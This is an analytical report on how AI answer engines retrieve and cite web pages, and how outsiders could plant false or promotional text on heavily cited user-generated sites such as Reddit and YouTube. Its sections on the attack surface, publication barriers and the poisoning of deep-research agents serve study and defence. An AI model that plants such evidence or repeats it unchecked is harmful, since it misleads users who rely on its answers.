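# Manipulating AI answer engines through the few sites they cite most

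## How an answer engine turns web pages into an answer

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and returns a written answer, usually with links to some of the pages it used. Examples include ChatGPT search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google shows with its ordinary results. A language model writes the text, but much of the content comes from pages that other people published. Many of those pages are on Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube and similar sites, where ordinary users can publish or edit. Researchers call this material user-generated content, or UGC. Someone who adds to it may change the answers an engine returns to people who never visit the site.

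The problem became widely known through an accident. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. When someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the suggestions in the overview included mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The technology site Futurism reported that the advice almost certainly came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. The joke was a reply in a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", which is worded much like the search. It had eight upvotes, according to a copy of the Futurism article on downes.ca.

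Later that month, in the blog post *AI Overviews*, Google attributed such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It also explained a second embarrassing answer, about how many rocks a person should eat. Practically nobody had ever asked Google that question, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to it. Google called this a data void, meaning a query for which few reliable pages exist, so that almost any page on the subject can supply the answer.

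Google then restricted satire, and also user-generated content in answers that could mislead. The glue advice persisted for a while, and 9to5Google found overviews that repeated it, drawing on news articles about the affair. By 12 June, Fortune (2024) reporters who searched for pizza, cheese and glue got no overview. Google kept forums in the product, though. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, by Google vice president Budaraju (2026), announced link features meant to connect users with "authentic voices". According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the content these features highlight includes first-hand perspectives from public discussions.

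### From a question to a cited answer

Google's documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models uses the question "Who won Euro 2024?", about the football championship, to show the whole process.

The model first estimates whether a search would improve the answer. According to PPC Land, an earlier version of Google's system gave each question a score from 0 to 1 for how much fresh web data would help, then compared the score with a threshold, 0.3 by default. A question about the price of a cryptocurrency scored high, while one about the chemical formula of water scored low. Newer Gemini models make this estimate internally. If the model doesn't search, it answers from its training data, so newly posted pages can't affect the answer.

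If the model does search, it first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In this example it writes one, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Broader questions produce several, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user with a lawn full of weeds, whose question might lead to separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The model can also search in rounds. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher asking about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for drug development on that protein and then, after processing the results, search for news of one particular compound.

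Outsiders cannot predict these queries precisely. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface, which shows the searches. The model split each question into about four queries and kept 43% of the user's words. In 28% of its queries, it added a brand the user had not named. When Chen and Koudas asked the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7%.

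The queries then go to a search backend, which holds an index of pages that a crawler has already collected. The backend returns a list of candidate pages, typically with a title and a short extract for each. It cannot return a page that is missing from the index. Google requires that a page be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with an extract. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to partner search companies, so more than one index may be involved.

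The number of pages returned depends heavily on the model setting. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data stream behind the ChatGPT website between March and July 2026. The averages per answer were as follows.

| ChatGPT setting | Search queries | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
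| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because OpenAI withdrew two of the settings before the team could test them on all 80 questions. The count of cited pages includes supporting pages that the user may not see listed. Still, the Thinking setting ran eight times as many searches as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited about one more page.

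Ranking and filtering cut the candidates down to a shorter, ordered list. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker at this stage that scores each document for relevance and credibility. Google says its AI features depend on the same systems that block spam in ordinary search. The companies publish little about the signals they use.

The engine next selects passages, because the model often receives only part of a page. Microsoft's service for grounding answers in Bing results returns relevant chunks of pages, according to PPC Land, with five results by default and fifty at most. Bratseth, writing on the blog of Vespa, which supplies search software to Perplexity, quotes Perplexity as saying that a search system for AI must select sections and spans as well as documents. This makes it harder to influence an answer, because the engine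 may retrieve the right page but pass along a paragraph that does not contain the planted sentence.

In the last step, synthesis, the engine uses the question and the selected passages to write an answer with citations. Google's example answer has two sentences. The first gives the result of the final (Spain beat England 2–1) and links to Al Jazeera, and the second gives Spain's total of four titles and links to UEFA. Each link comes with start and end positions in the text, so software can show which words the link is supposed to support.

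*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) formalizes the process. The system turns a user's question $q_u$ into a set of queries $Q' = \{q_1, \dots, q_n\}$, which return a set of web sources $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_m\}$. It condenses these sources into summaries, and the model uses the summaries to write an answer $r$ made of sentences $l_1, \dots, l_k$. Each sentence $l_i$ has its own citation set $C_i \subseteq S$, which may be empty. A sentence with no source can therefore appear next to one with three, and a reader who skims the links may not notice. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

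### Retrieved, cited, mentioned

Retrieval, citation and mention are easy to confuse. The engine retrieves a page when a search returns it and its text reaches the model. It cites the page when the answer links to it, and it mentions a claim when the answer repeats it.

Answer engines don't cite most of the pages they retrieve. In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited had first appeared in the results of its own searches.

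A page can be cited without having much influence on the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes choosing a page as a source from using its language, evidence or facts in the answer. Its main finding, based on 602 prompts on ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity, is that the breadth of citation and the depth of use diverge sharply. For example, an answer may link to a long Reddit thread but use only one comment from it.

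Answer engines also mention brands without citing a page that names them. In Chen and Koudas's data, this was true of 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions. Chen and Koudas attribute these mentions to what the model learned in training. Some of the names could also have come from pages that ChatGPT retrieved and did not cite, so 46% is better read as an upper limit on the share that came from training. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) adds the case of a brand that appears repeatedly in answers while its own website gets no link. A page that someone else wrote about the brand can be the source of those mentions, so marketers and manipulators may find such pages more useful than the brand's own site.

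Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, turn the distinction into a measurement. Their subject is the deep-research agent, a kind of answer engine that runs many searches for one question and writes a long cited report. They call it exposure when altered text comes back from a search and reaches the agent. With $E$ for exposure and $M$ for a mention of the planted name,

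$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \cdot \Pr[M \mid E].$$

If the text reaches the model in half of all runs, and the model repeats it in half of those, a quarter of the reports contain it. The two rates can be multiplied because the team never saw a mention when the text had not reached the model. For a famous brand, the formula would need another term for mentions from the model's memory. The formula is useful for judging claims of success, since a high rate "once retrieved" can go with a low overall rate if the engine seldom retrieves the text.

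### The fast path and the slow path

Text on a website can reach an answer through live retrieval, described above, or through the data a company uses to train its next model. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and its GPTBot collects material that may go into training. A third program, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page when a user asks something. Site owners can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler, but if they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

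A new post can appear in answers within days through retrieval, and it can drop out again when a moderator deletes it or the ranking shifts. Training is slower because the post must stay online until a company collects it, pass any filtering the company applies, and then affect a model that may come out months later. If it does, a moderator can't remove that effect by deleting the post.

People often confuse training with live retrieval. In the glue case, the evidence points more towards live retrieval. Google said that it builds AI Overviews to show only information backed by top web results. The Reddit thread's title nearly repeated the search, as one would expect of a page found by a search engine. Later overviews also drew on news articles about the affair that were only weeks old, probably too recent to be in the model's training data. Critics blamed Google's decision to train the model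 on Reddit, as Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* reported. They had some reason to, since Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year to do so.

What a model learned in training affects which pages it retrieves. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model for recommendations, first without search and then with it. The model included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases if it had already named that brand from memory, compared with 11% otherwise.

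### Planted evidence

Poisoning here means placing false or promotional text where a model will use it as evidence. An answer engine's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can put such text. Much legal marketing uses the same places. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), also called answer engine optimisation (AEO), tries to make AI answers cite or mention a client, often just by improving the client's own website. It becomes astroturfing when coordinated posters pose as independent customers or experts. Google advises site owners that chasing inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking systems favour quality and its other systems block spam. Google has an interest in site owners believing this, though it may still be true.

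Planted evidence is a sentence like any other on the page, such as an opinion about a restaurant. It differs from prompt injection, a better-known attack on language models in which an attacker hides instructions in a page and hopes the model will obey them instead of its user. Planted evidence contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it.

The other attack poisons a closed document store. Many companies connect a model to a fixed collection of their own files, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG (the term also covers web search). Researchers have shown that a few malicious documents in such a collection can change the answers to chosen questions. Those experiments generally assume that the attacker can write to the collection, which Zhang and colleagues consider often unrealistic for a private or curated one. On the open web, anyone with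 an ordinary account can publish text, but an engine may never retrieve it. Getting new pages to the top of search results is hard enough to support an industry that Zhang and colleagues put at more than $80 billion a year. They point out that an attacker can skip this work by adding text to a page that engines already retrieve.

Such an attack succeeds only if the engine keeps returning to the page or site, outsiders can write there, the text stays up long enough to be indexed or read during a live visit, and the model repeats it.

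Most pages fail the first condition. Jiang and colleagues asked each of their 80 questions 20 times. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in 14 or more. Sites appeared more consistently than individual pages, because repeated runs often found different pages on the same site. An attacker also wants a page that comes up for many differently worded questions on a topic, which Zhang and colleagues call recurrence.

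Liu and colleagues study the second condition, which they call the publication barrier, meaning how hard it is for a new account to post text on a site. They describe a "citation–governance gap" that occurs when an engine repeatedly cites a site on which newcomers can easily post. The company that runs the engine chooses the sources, but a different company, with its own rules and moderators, controls who may post on them. The number of popular sources that fall into this gap varies by engine and topic, and has to be measured.

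The third condition is time. In Liu and colleagues' live tests, the engines that cited a new post took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so, which gives moderators a short time to act. The fourth condition is that the model uses the text, since it may receive the text but rely on other evidence.

The glue joke met all four conditions, though nobody intended it to. It met the first only narrowly, because the reports tie the thread to a search about sliding cheese. A deliberate campaign would need a page that comes up for a whole topic.

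## Which sites engines cite and who can write on them

A campaign that plants text on a popular site depends on how often an engine cites that site and whether outsiders can post there. Both vary widely. In the broadest comparison so far, the 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of one engine's citations and 70.8% of another's. Many heavily cited sites let ordinary users publish, although Reddit, near the top of several lists, is one of the harder ones for a newcomer to post on.

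### Measuring concentration

Researchers usually collect a set of answers and count the links by domain, such as wikipedia.org. If $c_d$ of the $C$ links in a sample go to domain $d$, that domain's citation share is

$$s_d = \frac{c_d}{C}.$$

The top-k share adds up the $k$ most cited domains. With $c_{(1)}$ for the largest count, $c_{(2)}$ for the next and so on,

$$T_k = \frac{c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(k)}}{C}.$$

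To compare two engines, researchers list the most cited domains of each, $A$ and $B$, and divide the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. This is the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two top-10 lists with eight domains in common contain 12 different domains between them, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

All of these measures count citations, because outsiders can seldom see which other pages an engine retrieved.

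### How much the top sites receive

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten engines 120 questions, about half of them in Chinese. Four engines serve mainly English-speaking users (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six serve mainly Chinese users (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, had the most concentrated citations. Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao received 20.0% of them, and the top 20 sites received 70.8%. DeepSeek had the least concentrated citations, with 3.1% going to its most cited site and 20.5% to its top 20. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most, at 3.2%, and Perplexity cited YouTube most, at 3.7%. Google AI and Grok both cited Reddit most.

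The engines also favour different sites. The average Jaccard overlap between two top-20 lists was 0.201, so a typical pair of engines shared six or seven of their 20 sites. Google AI and Grok were much closer, sharing eight of their top ten. Text on a single site would therefore reach the users of some engines and miss others. Reddit had 572 citations in the sample, from only four engines, while the Chinese shopping site SMZDM had 268, from all ten.

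How concentrated the citations are also depends on the kind of question. Liu and colleagues asked 30 questions of each of four kinds. For each kind, the table shows the percentage of citations that went to the top 20 sites, with figures for six of the engines and the median of all ten.

| Engine | Product advice | Technical documentation | News | Experience and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38.5 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 29.9 |
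| Google AI | 48.2 | 49.8 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
| Grok | 47.5 | 41.9 | 27.2 | 44.4 |
| Perplexity | 46.1 | 38.7 | 27.7 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek | 37.6 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| Wenxin | 82.2 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| Median of ten engines | 46.8 | 41.5 | 30.7 | 45.2 |

News was the least concentrated category on most engines. Product advice was among the most concentrated, and it is also where a seller has the most to gain from a planted recommendation.

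DeepSeek's figure is higher in every category than its overall 20.5%, partly because small samples raise the figure. In a sample of 200 citations, 20 sites would receive 10% even if every link went to a different site, and some cells of the table are based on samples that small. Another reason is that different sites lead on different topics. On ChatGPT, the most cited site received between 4.8% and 8.2% of the citations in each category, but no site received more than 3.2% overall. If one site had led in all four categories, its overall share would have been at least 4.8%.

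In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) took 712 real user queries in English about politics, health and the environment from two public datasets and entered them on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations. This share is near the bottom of the range that Liu and colleagues found, partly because it pools four engines that cite different domains most often.

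In this sample, government websites received 33.0% of the citations within the top 25, or about 7.9% of all citations. Wikipedia received 15.2% (about 3.6% of all citations), and social media sites including Reddit and YouTube received 8.8% (about 2.1%).

More than three quarters of the citations went to sites outside the top 25, and most of the domains in the sample appeared only once. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages they could collect through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of them. Only 2.9% of the flagged pages were on the top 25 domains. AI-written pages are not necessarily false or manipulative, but the result suggests that someone could get mass-produced pages into answers without using the popular platforms.

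Answers about companies, by contrast, spread their citations across many sites. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 131,514 citations from answers in 12 languages about 66 brands, mostly from Nordic, Baltic and central European countries. Wikipedia received 4.4% of the citations, YouTube 2.1% and Reddit 0.5%. The top ten domains together received about 11%, and the top 3,863 received 80%. In a separate Polish dataset of 35,880 citations, YouTube ranked first with 6.38%, and Polish Wikipedia received 0.83%. Four recruitment and career sites had more than twice as many citations as Polish Wikipedia.

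Wikipedia's share is fairly similar in several of these samples: 3.2% for ChatGPT in Liu and colleagues' data, 3.6% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's and 4.4% in Żatuchin's larger dataset. Reddit's share varies more. It was 3.3% across the ten engines in Liu and colleagues' data, which included many questions about products and personal experience, and a seventh of that in Żatuchin's.

The highest concentration figure is for news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. The top 20 news outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. But news made up 9% of all citations in the dataset. At that average rate, Reuters would have about 2% of all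 OpenAI's citations, and the actual share is higher because OpenAI's models cited news more often than the others did.

Yang also calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It adds up the differences in citations between every pair of outlets, counting each pair once, and scales the total. With $U$ outlets, $N$ citations in all and $x_i$ citations to outlet $i$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{U N}.$$

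The Gini coefficient is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single outlet gets nearly all of them. Perplexity's models scored 0.77 and Google's 0.69, even though Google's top 20 outlets had a larger share of citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, which raised its score. The share of citations going to the top outlets is a better guide to how much a manipulator could gain from a few sites.

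A site that engines cite often can still be hard to manipulate. Reuters, for example, employs reporters and editors, and a stranger can't add a paragraph to its stories.

### Why published figures disagree

Industry reports often give Reddit and Wikipedia far larger shares than these. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT referral traffic to websites drops by 52% in one month*, Wikipedia had nearly 13% of ChatGPT's citations in the summer of 2025, and Reddit, Wikipedia and the technology site TechRadar together had 22%. In a study by the marketing software company Semrush, as summarised by the marketing agency Stan Ventures, Reddit peaked that August near 60% and Wikipedia above 55%.

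The Semrush figures are so high mainly because they count answers, while the others count citations. An answer may have ten links, and a site needs only one of them to appear in that answer. If each of an answer's $n$ citations goes to a site with probability $s$, independently of the others, the fraction of answers that cite the site at least once is

$$a = 1 - (1 - s)^n.$$

With ten citations per answer, a site with a citation share of 3.83% appears in about 32% of answers, and one with 0.52% in about 5%. Reddit has had both shares on ChatGPT, as described below. A site needs only 8.8% of the citations to appear in 60% of answers, so a report that Reddit is in 60% of answers and a report that it gets 9% of citations could describe the same data.

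Citations in an answer aren't really independent, because the engine picks them all for the same question. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, described an answer in which six of the eight citations went to one subreddit, as Reddit calls its topic forums. Let $m$ be the average number of links to a site in those answers that cite it at all. Then

$$a = \frac{ns}{m}.$$

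This holds whether or not the links are independent. In the 3.83% example, $m$ would be about 1.2 if they were independent. If links to Reddit always came in groups of six, Reddit would appear in only 6% of answers at the same share.

An average share can also hide differences between topics. Suppose a site receives 7.66% of the citations on half of all topics and none on the rest. Its average share is still 3.83%, but it would appear in about 55% of answers on the first group of topics and 27% of answers overall. A seller of running shoes cares about answers on running shoes, so an average over all topics could badly understate the effect of a planted post.

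The choice of questions explains much of the remaining disagreement. Logs of what people ask answer engines aren't public, so researchers write their own questions or use those of people who joined a research platform. In the larger of Żatuchin's two datasets, for example, Wikipedia received 3.71% of the citations in answers to Polish questions, more than four times its share in the smaller, Polish dataset. But the two datasets used different brands and prompts, and the lower share counts only the Polish-language edition of Wikipedia.

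How researchers count citations can matter even more. Gemini's links often pass through a Google redirect address that hides the real site, so Żatuchin replaced 23,027 of these with the names of the sites behind them. Otherwise, the redirect address would have been the most cited "site" in the data, with 17.5% of citations, about four times as many as Wikipedia. His November 2026 revision also withdrew an earlier claim that 85.7% of citations went to sites the brands didn't own, because he could no longer reproduce it.

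Pooling engines also gives the most weight to those that cite the most links. Grok averaged 52 citations per question and Qwen fewer than seven, so Grok supplied 36% of Liu and colleagues' sample. Perplexity supplied 69% of Żatuchin's larger dataset. *The 50 Websites AI Engines Cite Most in 2026* (Torossian, 2026), an index under the brand of the public relations firm 5W, combines five engines into one ranking "synthesized from 680M+ citations", led by Reddit, Wikipedia, YouTube, LinkedIn and Forbes. A single ranking hides how little the engines' lists overlap, however many citations go into it.

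Results also depend on whether researchers query an engine through its public website or its programming interface. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public websites because earlier work had found that the two gave different responses. They also found that 8.8% of responses had no citations. A site's share of citations leaves out these responses, so it overstates how often users see the site.

Most of the large industry counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Promptwatch, the source of the Reddit figures above, sells tools for generative engine optimisation, and Ahrefs and Semrush sell marketing software. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers. These companies' customers have more reason to pay if AI citations seem important and hard to follow. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no such product, described Promptwatch's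 reports as content marketing that still gives credible hints of hidden changes in the engines (Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*). That seems about right, and the counts are more useful for detecting changes than for establishing a site's true share.

### Reddit's falls on ChatGPT

The share of ChatGPT answers that cite Reddit has changed abruptly at least twice. In mid-September 2025, it dropped within a few days from its peak near 60% of sampled answers to about 10%, according to Stan Ventures. Wikipedia's share fell below 20%. Perplexity's citations changed only mildly over the same period.

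Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell again in August 2026. According to Promptwatch figures reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, it averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August. By 14 August it was below 1%, and it then averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Reddit's citations fell much less on Google, by 11% in AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

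Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. One popular explanation is that ChatGPT changed how it searches. Search Engine Journal reported that the proportion of its background searches restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% on 8 August. Willison linked the change to the release of GPT-5.6 that month. If ChatGPT goes directly to sites it has already chosen, other sites will lose citations.

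Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, pointed out that the timing doesn't quite fit the explanation. The explanation also can't account for the smaller declines at Google. Restricted searches can also favour Reddit, as in Mohanadasan's example, where ChatGPT searched a single subreddit for posts up to ten years old. Mohanadasan concluded that the drop depended on the query and that ChatGPT had not excluded Reddit. Promptwatch's co-founder Klaas Foppen thought a change in ChatGPT's choice of sources was the obvious candidate, but he could not rule out a fault in Promptwatch's data collection.

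It isn't clear whether Reddit has recovered. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October 2026 that government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen in ChatGPT's US rankings, while sites that publish explainers had fallen. Ahrefs updated its ranking, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), on 3 November, and the summary still lists Reddit first, ahead of Wikipedia and Amazon. But the ranking first appeared in September 2025, and the summary may be older than the update.

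This instability makes long campaigns risky, because people who spend months building a presence on one site can lose most of its effect on an engine in a week, for reasons they can't discover. A shift towards official sources would also make the remaining citations harder to influence. Live manipulation is further limited because, according to Southern's October report, most answers ChatGPT gave to logged-out free users involved no search.

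### Who can post on the cited sites

Liu and colleagues checked whether each engine's most cited domains let ordinary users publish. On average, 8.2 of the top ten did, with a range of six to ten across engines, and 12.7 of the top 20 did. The team checked domains rather than individual pages, so these numbers don't mean that ordinary users wrote 82% of the cited pages. A cited YouTube video, for example, might come from a television network or from someone who opened a channel that week.

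In April 2026 the team tested how hard it was for newcomers to publish. They chose 22 platforms that engines cited often or widely, tried to register three accounts on each, and attempted up to 20 harmless posts per account. They also checked the platforms' documentation. They rated the difficulty of opening an account, the limits on posting, the delay for review and the risk of deletion.

Fifteen of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Fourteen of the platforms were Chinese and eight were English-language. Of the English-language platforms, YouTube, LinkedIn, Medium, GitHub, Facebook and Instagram were comparatively open. Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media companies.

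Reddit was the most cited site in the researchers' sample. It was easy to join but one of the hardest sites for a new account to post on, because many of its communities require a record of earlier participation and the researchers rated it as strict on deleting posts. YouTube was the second most cited and had low barriers to video at every stage. An attacker would have to weigh how often a site is cited against how easy it is to post there, and might prefer a less cited site with weak controls.

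The test's 22 platforms did not include Wikipedia, the site that ChatGPT cited most. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but other editors can quickly undo the change, so being able to post there is little evidence that the text will last. The test also used harmless posts, and moderators might treat advertising or false claims differently. A post that survives a short test might not survive for months. The researchers chose platforms that engines cited often and that were likely to accept posts, so 15 of 22 is not an estimate for cited sites in general.

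### Barriers in political answers

Two related studies classify the sources of political answers by how hard it would be to publish on them. The first, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the positions of five US and nine Japanese parties. Each model answered 20 questions about each party five times, all on 4 September 2025, for a total of 4,200 answers.

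The researchers defined a content-injection barrier for each citation, meaning how hard it is to place content on the cited site. Sites where users or owners can publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, have a low barrier. News media and companies have a medium barrier because they have editorial processes, and universities and governments have a high one. The researchers put the website of the party in question in a separate class, called primary sources, and did the same for rival parties' sites. Two AI models classified the websites by their addresses and registration records, and the researchers settled any disagreements between the models.

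The parties' own sites received 61% to 63% of citations in answers about Japan and 27% to 44% in answers about the United States. Low-barrier sites received 30.9% of Gemini's citations in US answers and 19.9% in Japanese answers. OpenAI's model cited low-barrier sites in 7.2% of cases in Japan. The paper's introduction gives a general figure of about 30% for low-barrier sites, which fits Gemini's US answers but none of the Japanese results.

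The second study, by Mochizuki and Noguchi, used new questions, 13 parties and 3,861 answers from May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 now gave low-barrier sites at most 0.1% of its citations in either the United States or Japan. In US answers, 67.2% of its citations went to the party's own site. Gemini gave low-barrier sites 12.9% of its citations in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. Claude relied more on news media and companies, which received 59.3% of its US citations. Gemini's US figure is less than half what it was in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the questions and the version of Gemini, so the drop doesn't establish that the engine improved.

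Several of the researchers behind both studies, including Mochizuki and Noguchi, work for QueryLift, a company in Tokyo. Their classification conflicts with Liu and colleagues' test on Reddit, which Mochizuki and colleagues count as low-barrier because anyone can register. Liu and colleagues found that registering was easy but what came after was harder. The owner of a personal website can publish anything there, but may have trouble getting an engine to retrieve it. The figures on politics therefore measure how much an engine cites sources without editors, which isn't quite the same as how easily someone could manipulate the engine.

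Low-barrier sources also seem to influence answers less than their citation counts imply. Both studies compared each sentence of an answer with each sentence of a cited page and recorded the closest match in meaning. Matches tended to be closer for the parties' own sites than for low-barrier ones. In the 2026 study, low-barrier sources received 17.2% of Gemini's citations in Japan but supported only 9.8% of the answer text that had citations attached. A close match doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that page, since many pages may contain the same fact.

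Mochizuki and Noguchi also tested whether the models cited different sources for different users. They gave the models three user profiles: a neutral person who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed conservative and a well-informed progressive. The mix of sources hardly changed. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was at most 0.06 for differences between profiles, compared with 0.33 in the United States for differences between models. If this holds more widely, text on one well-placed page could reach users with very different political views.

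The party in the question mattered much more. When the question was about the Republicans, who were in power, Claude and Gemini gave the party's own site 0.9% of citations. For the other four US parties together, the figures were 21.3% for Claude and 19.8% for Gemini. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because news media and companies made up most of the difference, and a stranger can't easily publish in a newspaper. Three of the four opposition parties were also very small, so there may be less independent writing about them to cite.

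One engine might cite fewer official pages than another because its search returns fewer, or because its model leaves out more of the ones it receives. To find out which, Mochizuki and Noguchi ran searches through Brave, an independent search engine, and compared the top ten results with the citations. When the results contained few party pages, the answers usually cited few as well. The researchers infer that search, including the queries the model writes, affects exposure more than the model's selection among the results does.

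The evidence for this is mixed. Claude's citations matched the search results most closely on questions about the Republicans, with an average difference of 0.3 percentage points in the share of party pages. But that share was close to zero in both, so a large difference was hardly possible. In Japan, Claude's average difference was about 27 points, while GPT-5's was between 22 and 50 points, depending on the country and party. GPT-5 may have chosen official pages from an ordinary set of results, or its own search may have returned more of them than Brave did. Researchers would need the results each engine received to tell these explanations apart.

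## How engines choose pages and weigh sources

An engine's search system may return one source more often than others, or its model may rely on that source more when writing the answer. An antitrust case has revealed part of how Google selects pages. Researchers have tested how models weigh sources, mostly on models they can run themselves.

### Before the model reads anything

*United States v. Google* concerned Google's monopoly in search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in September on which data Google must share with its rivals. The ruling also describes how Google grounds its Gemini models, which means giving them search results to answer from. An internal system called FastSearch produces a short ranked list of web results for this purpose. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower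 quality. Other companies can ground a model through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, but they receive information from the results without the ranked list, so they can't study the ranking.

FastSearch is built on a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed. Google engineer Pandu Nayak explained them to the company's expert witness in a call, and the notes became a trial exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google's traditional approach resembled Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page mainly by the query words it contains. RankEmbed instead turns the query and the page into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the dot product of the two:

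$$s(q,d) = \sum_i q_i d_i.$$

If each list had only two numbers and the query's list was (0.8, 0.6), a page with the list (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 and a page with (0, 1) would score 0.60. The first page would rank higher even if it shared no words with the query.

According to the notes, RankEmbed is very good on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. At trial, however, Nayak testified that a later version particularly helped with rare queries. Both could be true if RankEmbed improved on the older methods but still ranked results for rare queries badly. In that case, FastSearch would be weakest in data voids.

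Google's search system rewrites queries, in addition to any rewriting by the model. During the call, Nayak searched for a professor's name and "umass". An internal window showed the system expanding the abbreviation to University of Massachusetts and considering another spelling of the surname. Someone trying to match the exact wording of a search therefore has to guess both sets of changes.

Ordinary Google Search combines RankEmbed with many other signals. It uses more than 100 raw signals, which feed into a few top-level ones such as quality and popularity. PageRank, for example, contributes to quality by measuring how closely links connect a page to a known good source. Popularity appears to depend on visits in Google's Chrome browser and the number of links to the page. Another signal, Navboost, uses 13 months of data on which results people clicked. According to the notes, a top-level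 signal $T$ is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals $x_i$:

$$T = \sum_i w_i \log x_i.$$

Doubling a raw signal therefore adds $w_i \log 2$, whatever its starting value. If the signal were a count of links, going from 10 links to 20 would help as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A new page could gain quickly at first, but a page with 10 links would need about ten doublings to reach 10,000.

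Someone who adds a comment to a popular thread may avoid this problem. The signals described here mostly apply to whole pages, so I infer that the comment could benefit from links and clicks the thread has collected over years, though Google may also score comments separately. Quality and popularity also help Google decide how often to crawl a page, so it may pick up new text on a popular page sooner.

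People have manipulated these signals before. When Google judged pages partly by the number of links to them, advertisers built large websites of useless content to get into the results and earn money from the visitors. Google had to develop new signals in response. It also avoids simply predicting clicks, because people can easily fake them.

It isn't clear how many of these protections apply to each AI product. In its guide for website owners, announced in May 2026, Google says its AI features are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". RankEmbed is one of those ranking signals, so the statement could be true of a shorter ranking that uses RankEmbed but omits other signals. The notes from the call mention FastSearch in connection with Vertex AI and the Gemini app, but not AI Overviews, which Google says combine a customised Gemini model with its quality and ranking systems.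 AI Overviews may therefore have stricter filters than the Gemini app.

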